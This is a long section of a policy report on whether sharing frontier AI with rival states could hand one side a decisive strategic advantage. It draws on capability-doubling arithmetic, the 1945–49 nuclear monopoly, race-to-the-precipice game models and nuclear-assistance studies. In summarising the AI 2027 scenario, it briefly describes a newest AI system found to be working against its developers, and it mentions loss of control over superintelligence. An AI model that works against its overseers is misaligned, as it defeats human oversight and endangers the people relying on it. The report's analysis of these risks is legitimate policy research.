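So far in this report, a head start has meant extra months in which a criminal or a careless official might do harm. Between rival states it could matter more, because the leading country might use those months to become so powerful that no other country could ever catch up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If a few months can produce such a lead, sharing a frontier model with a great power could risk far more than a few extra incidents.

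### Why the pace of progress matters

Bostrom compares the gap between rivals with how fast AI improves once it can improve itself (chapter summarised for a reading group in KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). In his historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such leads seldom let anyone dominate, because the follower soon had something nearly as good. But if AI improves fast enough, a follower only a few months behind will have a system that is badly out of date.

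Suppose capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's capability is then

2^(L/d)

times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |

The two middle columns match a real trend, while monthly doubling is still hypothetical. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the current pace, a developer four months ahead has a model that can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's can.

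The formula assumes a steady pace, but Bostrom was concerned with progress that speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows the same path four months behind. The leader begins with 1.17 times the rival's capability. It has 1.33 times as much after a year, twice as much after 20 months, and five times as much after 23 months, although the rival is still four months behind. This pattern would have to end before month 24, when capability would become infinite. But the example shows how a rival could begin its own rapid rise and still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

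These ratios do not measure military power. A model that can finish 16-hour jobs does not make a state's army twice as strong as that of a rival whose model can manage only eight-hour jobs. Military power also depends on particular abilities. A system that could locate every nuclear submarine might upset the balance between nuclear states even if it were only slightly better overall than the rival's, while a much better system without that ability might change little.

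In a reply to KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical that a single project could get far enough ahead. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, so a team with a four-month lead would have to double its productivity every nine days. AI companies have since become much bigger, and on the same reasoning, one spending $40 billion a year would need a 250-fold increase, or eight doublings of about two weeks each.

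A large state would need much less. A country with a quarter of the world's output could match everyone else combined by tripling its productivity while theirs stayed the same. A four-month lead would be enough if productivity doubled every two and a half months. But the country's whole economy, including its farms and shipyards, would have to improve at that pace, and nothing outside software has improved nearly that fast.

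### The case that a short lead could decide

Software is also where runaway progress looks most plausible. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine ways AI could speed up its own development. It might write better AI software for existing chips, design better chips, or eventually help build and run the factories that make them. They expect power to become concentrated in one country or company if better software is enough on its own, but they expect many countries and industries to share in the process if it also needs chip factories and their suppliers. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader can keep improving its AI without waiting for new chips or factories.

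The best-known story of such a contest is AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China steals an American company's model early in 2027 and is about two months behind by the autumn. By then AI has sped up research so much that two months is a substantial lead. The Americans find signs that their newest system is working against them and have to decide whether to risk slowing down. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

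A lead could also matter without a sudden jump. Many people expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spreading among many countries through trade and stolen technology. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one actor could still dominate under these conditions. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that a corporation can hoard its ideas if it only needs to do so for a few years, or even months.

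By the autumn of 2026 there was some evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The share had been below 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

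Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic's own model is not an ideal judge of its own contribution, and AI leading a quarter of the work does not mean that research goes a quarter faster. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, because a consistent bias would affect both months.

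The best outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

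Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI also sees coding agents speeding up its research, though its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes their performance as uneven.

METR's assessment changed several forecasts within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI researchers it would rather keep than its entire human research staff. In August, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance before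 2029.

These forecasts extend a short trend a long way. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and used staff estimates of their own productivity as one input. METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of survey in May, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. However, Lifland and colleagues' previous forecasts had been too cautious, and even in the most aggressive of them, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

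### What could hold the leader back

Faster thinking does not speed up everything else. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of the same reading guide, cites the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb would not have finished in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. Linch argues that because AI progress also depends on chips and data, and has still doubled its pace, AI must already be speeding up research work by far more than a factor of two. But the same reasoning implies that chips and data will increasingly limit progress as research work gets faster.

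The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI fully develops its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. That point may still be some way off, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A country cannot build a chip factory in four months, so in that future the number of chips each side already had would matter at least as much as its lead in software.

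The leader would also have to turn better AI into national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by adopting a general-purpose technology widely, more than by inventing it first. In Ding's account, Germany was ahead in some of the most advanced science, but the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained many ordinary engineers, who spread new machines through the whole economy. Adoption can take decades, and a four-month lead hardly matters over that long a period. American factories needed roughly four decades to switch from steam to electric motors, mostly because the gains were small until owners rearranged the whole factory.

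Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe for a similar conclusion about AI, that a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier if AI improves gradually. Ding's thesis is convincing for hospitals, factories and most of an army, where people have to change how they work. It is less convincing for AI research and hacking, which need little beyond software, computers and a few skilled people. AI might also do much of the work of adopting AI, but nobody knows how much faster that would make adoption.

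Rivals would also try to keep up with the leader or stop it. Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting the assumption behind most calls for a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the leader's capability would have to jump so quickly that rivals could neither keep up nor intervene, and the new system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Rivals who believed this would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would keep pace if they could steal its results. Otherwise, they might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with hacking or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

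A leader could avoid this choice between theft and attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide how close it was, or if they thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman think none of the three is promising. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so the leader would have no reason to hurry. A large AI project uses too much electricity, equipment and staff to hide easily. A rival that expected to win would have to be very close behind, leaving no time for safety work. Even the winner might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it might become more powerful than their government.

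Governments might still race. In one example from the paper, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own, although both countries would prefer that neither did.

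The prediction of attack is the least certain part of the argument. A government would have to start a fight with a nuclear power because of a forecast, possibly one as changeable as the forecasts of November 2026. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, some Americans called for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own, but the US government did not start one.

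### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted just over four years, from the first test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. That is about seven times as long as the current American lead in AI, and the bomb was the most destructive weapon anyone had ever built. If any lead could have let one country dominate the rest, this one looks like a good candidate.

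The United States gained a good deal from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Over the next four years, the bomb probably reassured Western European governments facing a much larger Soviet army.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not give Washington control over Soviet policy. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those planes could not yet carry atomic bombs. Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

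The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked because bombs were hard to make. The United States had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

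In the comments on KatjaGrace's summary, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and then quickly built more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing huge areas of land and much of its army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The small stockpile and the 1949 study support Lumifer, at least for the first few years. An attack would have become much more destructive as the stockpile grew, but President Truman was unwilling to start a war, which also helps explain why the United States did not use its lead to dominate.

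Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

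Besides the stolen design, Soviet scientists had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and a shortage of uranium seriously hindered them at first. Soviet teams took about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide from Germany in 1945, which some participants later thought had saved about another year. So research secrets were very useful to a country that already had excellent physicists and was prepared to spend enormous sums, but they would have been almost useless to most other countries.

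American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. AI companies publish far more about their models than the Soviet government did about its bomb, but a secret project could still surprise a rival counting on a fixed lead.

The case supports much of the argument against short leads. The United States produced bombs slowly and held back, and the Soviet Union caught up with the help of theft. By the end of 1950 the United States had roughly 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. That 60-to-one lead did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, so having an AI that can do tasks twice as long as a rival's can seems unlikely to be decisive by itself.

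But AI systems can help to design better AI systems, which atomic bombs could not do for bombs. A company can also copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns as soon as training ends, whereas the United States had to build each bomb separately. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a lead at today's pace of progress would not decide a contest, but much weaker evidence about a lead gained while AI is rapidly improving AI. If capability started doubling every month, it would double 48 times in four years, the length of the monopoly, which is far outside what we can judge from the history of nuclear weapons.

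At the pace of AI progress in late 2026, a lead of a few months probably would not settle a contest between the United States and China. It could if AI research sped up several times over, depended mostly on software, and quickly led to abilities that defeated nuclear deterrence. All three together seem less likely than not over the next few years, but METR's assessment has made such a speedup harder to dismiss.

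### What sharing would give a contender

If a contest of this kind is possible, it matters a great deal whether a treaty gives a rival permission to use a frontier model, a copy of the model's weights, or the research used to make it.

A rival that can use the model through its owner's service can have it write code, analyse experiments and suggest ideas. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 1.7 times faster and the rival has no useful AI of its own. Without access to the leader's model, the rival makes 12 months of progress in a year, while the leader makes progress that would have taken 20.4 months without AI, so the gap grows by 8.4 months. With equally good access, the rival might keep up.

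This exaggerates the benefit for China, whose companies already have capable models that speed up their work. The rival would also need enough computers for its experiments, and it might hesitate to send its research plans to a service that the other side controls and can cut off. Access probably provides a modest speed-up now, but could provide a much larger one if AI starts to do most of the research.

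A rival with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model for military work and secretly use it to develop its own next model. But a one-off gift only spares the rival the wait for that one model, so the rival will end up where it would have been anyway unless it uses the extra months to speed up its research.

The number of chips would matter too. In KatjaGrace's discussion, a reader called Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it, and another reader answered that the code might be designed for different computing resources. Even if the weights run perfectly, a rival with fewer chips may get less work from them. By the earlier estimate, 72% of recent AI computing capacity ended up in the United States and 10% in China, so American developers could together run about seven copies of a model for every copy run in China. If China were given the weights,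 it would have the same model but far fewer copies doing AI research in parallel.

For a country that has plenty of chips, the research is probably the most valuable thing to receive. A training method can improve the current model and every later one, and the owner cannot take it back once the rival's engineers understand it. Anthropic's description of its redactions to METR's evidence as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" is consistent with this. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI researcher of the kind they expect in 2027, and perhaps the weights as well. If they are right, a treaty that shared the recipe would add less to proliferation than it first appears to, but a voluntary transfer could still come sooner and include engineers to explain the recipe.

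A clause that covered only the use of released models would therefore affect a great-power contest much less than one that created a joint research laboratory. Members of the laboratory would see new models before their release and could learn the methods behind them.

Most countries that might join a treaty are not in this contest. Katzke and Futerman think only well-resourced states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories could develop superintelligence first, and they name the United States with its allies and possibly China. Ethiopia would not become a contender if it received the world's best model, because it has too few chips to run the model at scale or train a successor. Its use of the model could still lead to the kinds of incident estimated earlier, but fear of a decisive strategic advantage is no reason to refuse it access.

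Ethiopia's membership would affect the contest mainly if a contender gained something through it. If Ethiopia had only supervised use, a Chinese or American company might secretly borrow a few accounts until the owner noticed. If Ethiopia held a copy of the weights, it would be one more place from which a contender could steal the whole model.

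## Does sharing calm a race or intensify it?

Sharing can also change how hard the countries at the frontier race each other. A leader that gives away part of its lead may skip safety tests to rebuild it, or its rival may slow down because sharing already gives it much of what it wanted. Researchers have studied both possibilities with simple mathematical models. These give different answers about whether a smaller gap makes a race safer, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the side that is behind can do.

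### When safety costs speed

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival's AI works. E stands for enmity, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

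Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the laggard must choose a safety level just over Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − E). Cutting corners does not pay as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ / E,

so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

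If enmity is 0.5, one of the two values that Armstrong and colleagues plot, and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the leader shares enough research to halve its lead, it chooses a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
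|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues also mention sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust, which would lower enmity. In the table, halving the enmity exactly offsets halving the lead. Sharing therefore calms this race only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. That seems hard to achieve between the United States and China, because building trust usually takes years, far longer than the afternoon a rival might need to copy a file.

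The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. If the teams are evenly matched, a tiny cut in safety is enough to win the whole prize, so each undercuts the other until no safety is left.

### What the rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. Two states again trade safety against performance, but better performance only improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose performance is better by k wins with probability

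1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With k = 0.1, the better state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

Learning a rival's capability can lead states to compete less if the gap is wide, or to cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with very hostile states in their preprint (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), public knowledge becomes more dangerous once m, the decisiveness of the race, exceeds about 6.

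The preprint supports its model with two examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have calmed that race. In contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 pushed the United States to speed up by revealing that the race was close. Both examples fit the model, but its authors chose them as illustrations, so they are a weak test of it.

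A treaty that shared models already on sale would reveal little about the gap between leader and laggard, since anyone can look up those models' test scores. Sharing unreleased models could reveal a lot, and the effect on the race would depend on whether the laggard found it was closer to the leader than it had thought.

Neither model lets a state react to its rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, but a pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing is. For risks in between, either can happen.

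With pacing, the leader may stop and let the follower catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety allows. In this model, closing the gap can help calm a race, but only if the leader expects its rival to slow down too. In one numerical example, a leader that slows against a rival determined to race gets about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, which is enough to keep it racing.

Openness also helps in this model. If firms keep new models secret for a while before release, a cheat can build a larger lead before the other firm responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows a race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage.

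These results are compatible, because knowing that a rival is close is dangerous when each side has one chance to act but useful when each can watch the other and respond in time. Sharing a model under an agreement that includes inspections is therefore more likely to calm a race than giving away the same model with no way to check what the recipient does next.

### A laggard that gambles

A laggard may also be more reckless before it catches up than after. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, both states decide whether to use the technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster, but the greater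 their enmity, the more they mind losing.

If the laggard is not very hostile, or not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader expects to lose if it avoids the risk, so it uses a technology it barely understands before it catches up. If it catches up completely, it can compete with less risk, and the danger to both sides falls.

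This suggests that sharing a little with a hostile rival that is behind could be worse than sharing nothing or everything. A little help could make a weak rival capable enough to have a reason to gamble when it had none before. But a leader is unlikely to share everything with a hostile rival, and doing so helps only if knowledge makes a technology safer to use at a given level of power. Model weights alone may provide the power without the knowledge.

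Sharing only safety research may not avoid this problem. Stafford and colleagues find that a modest safety improvement may lead rivals who had been avoiding the riskiest technologies to start using them, much as drivers with better brakes may brake later. This can cancel the safety benefit or even increase the danger.

Chinese developers in 2026 do not closely resemble desperate laggards. Z.ai and Moonshot both took precautions against hacking before they published their newest weights. But both are companies selling products, and a government that feared permanent defeat might behave differently.

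### Trading knowledge for restraint

The discussion so far has been about sharing as a gift. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader in the AI race could instead share benefits in exchange for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

Their model again has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each repeatedly chooses whether to do research, and the leader also chooses whether to share its findings. Knowledge brings ordinary economic and military benefits, which are larger for a state that has it to itself. Research may also lead to a breakthrough that gives the winner a great advantage and leaves the loser worse off. Before that point, research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

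The two states can make a deal in which the laggard gives up the dangerous line of research and the leader regularly shares some of its other discoveries. Each side keeps its word, even without a court to enforce the deal, because the other would otherwise go back to racing. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition, the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents.

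Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for being first is high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. They avoid it through a deal in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard gives up trying to win. A laggard that is very close behind would refuse because it has a good chance of winning. One that is very far behind would gladly accept, but the leader has little to fear from it and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

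Sharing knowledge with the laggard gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise, because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again. If the leader instead paid the laggard in cash every year, the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment does not help, because the laggard could take the money and carry on racing.

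The bargain holds because the shared knowledge would help the laggard in a race, so a sharing clause carries the risk that its critics fear. Access to a closed model is more like cash, because it may teach the laggard little about how to build one.

Stafford and Trager also find that the deal does not require perfect monitoring by either side. Their main assumption is that both states look far enough ahead to value the deal's future. A government that expected the breakthrough next year would have little future cooperation to lose.

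### A laggard only months behind

In this model, the laggard learns what the leader knows only through its own research or because the leader shares it. In the real race, a great deal also leaks. Stafford and Trager's scale is not measured in months, so it is unclear where China's lag of about seven months puts the two countries on it.

A lag that short seems too small to support a bargain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Near parity, a race is the most likely stable outcome unless the states think a catastrophe would be very harmful. With a wider gap, a leader worried about catastrophe may pause while the laggard races on to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

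But a country that keeps up mostly by copying can follow the leader closely and still be unable to pass it, because once it draws level there is nothing left to copy. Its lag in months therefore does not measure its chance of winning. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) includes this effect in a model of a pause between two countries. The laggard is six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because copying slows as the gap closes.

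Each country might secretly break the pause, so the other needs time to find out and respond. The less time it has, the more inspections it needs, and at some point the burden of inspections outweighs the benefits of the agreement. In Gan's main example, that happens when the laggard could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the catch-up time shrinks to 6.9 months after about a year and a half.

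| Share of the laggard's initial progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a leader that stops | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 months |
| None | 6.0 months | It cannot start |

The laggard is six months behind in every row, but the rows differ in how well it can do research by itself. If sharing taught its engineers to train frontier models without help, that would tend to move it down the table and make a pause harder to sustain. If sharing closed the gap completely, the length of the pause would depend on how long a lead a cheat needed. The pause could hold for 12.4 months if only a 12-month lead were decisive, but it could not start if a six-month lead were enough.

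Committing to the same safety research has the opposite effect in this model. If both countries do so and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the pause can hold for 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Gan assumes that this research does not help anyone build more capable AI, which may be optimistic, and the model leaves out the late-braking problem described above. The order of the rows seems more trustworthy than the exact numbers, which depend on invented payoffs for each country. Halving the cost of inspections extends the pause to at least 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the pause out.

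If Gan is roughly right, the gap between the United States and China may still be wide enough for a bargain, because China would find it harder to overtake the United States than you would expect from its seven-month lag. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, and guesses differ widely, as the dispute about distillation shows.

Fast diffusion also changes what the leader can offer. In the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, the leader can share older discoveries and keep its newest ones, so the gap stays about the same. If discoveries leak within seven months, the laggard already has anything older than that. To offer anything of value, the leader would have to share newer discoveries, which would narrow the gap.

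When capability spreads quickly anyway, a leader that shares gives up only a few months of exclusive use, and the laggard gains only those same months. A country would hardly give up its chance at a decisive technology to get existing methods about two months sooner. The offer would be worth more as insurance. If China expected American companies to become more secretive, or a treaty to stop the leaks, a guaranteed supply of knowledge could be valuable even though most of it is freely available today.

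Diffusion may also make cash payments work. They fail in Stafford and Trager's model because the laggard, once paid off, falls too far behind to threaten anyone. Take the simpler version of Gan's model, in which both sides advance at a constant speed, and suppose a laggard six months behind gets 80% of its progress from copying. If it stopped its own research and only copied, the gap would widen to 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 months, where copying alone would match the leader's pace. The laggard would be only six weeks further behind and could still threaten to race, so the leader would have a reason to keep paying.

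This works only if the deal lets the laggard keep copying and its engineers stay in practice. A treaty that stopped both would bring back the original problem. But fast diffusion strengthens the case for offering the laggard money or trade instead of frontier knowledge, because they add less to proliferation.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all these results come from models with two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. The choice is reasonable for the race itself, but extra contenders would probably make it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an enmity of 1 and no secrets, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites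 a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms similarly shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A sharing clause that turned a third country into a contender could therefore intensify the race even if it calmed the second country.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Katzke and Futerman, for example, explicitly assume, without argument, that states are rational and well informed. In the United States, companies own the discoveries that a treaty might share. They would lose their trade secrets, while the whole country would benefit from a calmer race. Those companies are also racing each other. If an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and seven months ahead of China, even a perfect deal with Beijing would leave it racing the American competitor.

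The capability gap varies by area, and negotiators could use that variation. Kimi K3 lagged further in hacking than in general ability, and China's shortage of chips is more serious than its shortage of ideas. The gap could be too small for a bargain in one area and too large in another. Negotiators might do better to trade across areas, for instance by offering help with medical AI in return for restraint in automated AI research. However, the same general-purpose model can often be used for both.

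Free-riding is a bigger problem for a treaty with many members. Most countries are too far behind for the leader to need their restraint in a race, so the argument for sharing benefits in exchange for restraint hardly applies to them. Those that could do some dangerous research would each bear the full burden of holding back but get only part of the benefit. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each of two players ignores half the harm from a disaster because that half falls on the other. If ten countries were equally exposed, each would ignore nine tenths of the harm.

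Open models make free-riding easier. The leader in Stafford and Trager's bargain can punish a country that cheats by sharing nothing more with it, but cannot stop it from downloading someone else's open model. A country that can get nearly the same thing for free has little reason to promise anything in return. For the threat of exclusion to work, the leader would need the cooperation of whoever publishes the best open models. In late 2026 those publishers are mostly in China, which is also the laggard the leader would be trying to restrain.

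## What happened when older technologies were shared or withheld?

All the models of a race assume that sharing helps the recipient. Nuclear technology is a useful test of this, because governments have exported it for peaceful purposes since the 1950s and historians know fairly well which recipients went on to build bombs. U.S. controls on computers and encryption show what happened when buyers could increasingly get the withheld technology elsewhere.

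### Nuclear help and nuclear weapons

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one state promised another peaceful nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or building research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

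However, Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty countries in these data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Four other scholars responded to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*.

According to Miller's summary, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found more proliferation among states that had received technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the fuel cycle, the steps that make reactor fuel and deal with it after use. This result does not cover the agency's help with treating cancer and breeding crops.

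Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used a narrower definition. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, which means helping a country design a weapon, supplying it with a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping it build plants that can produce such material by enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Twelve countries received such help between 1958 and 1997.

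Kroenig estimated each country's yearly risk of acquiring a weapon if it did not already have one. After controls for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, the coefficient for sensitive help was 2.093, which corresponds to a risk about eight times as high (e^2.093). The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly two to 28 times. The result also depends on three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan, and loses statistical significance if any two of them are left out.

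| Recipient | Supplier | First sensitive help | First weapon | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet Union | 1958 | 1964 | 6 |
| Israel | France | 1959 | 1967 | 8 |
| Pakistan | France, China | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |
| North Korea | Pakistan | 1997 | 2006 | 9 |

Israel is probably the clearest case of sharing that added to proliferation. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of a commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. It is hard to believe that Israel would have had a bomb by 1967 without this help.

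But six of the nine countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000 did so without sensitive assistance as Kroenig defines it, a definition that excludes espionage. Japan, Brazil and Taiwan received such assistance and never built a bomb. Kroenig also records assistance only as a yes or no, so very different transfers count the same. He lists Egypt as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing, although he writes in his case history that Egypt could not find a substantial supplier.

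Kroenig also tested whether ordinary help with research or power reactors had a similar effect. The estimate was negative in every version of the model and statistically significant in some, so countries that received this help may even have been less likely to get the bomb. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up weapons in return for help with civilian technology, may be working. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's result. The two findings may differ partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those that led to nothing, while Kroenig counted help with actual reactors.

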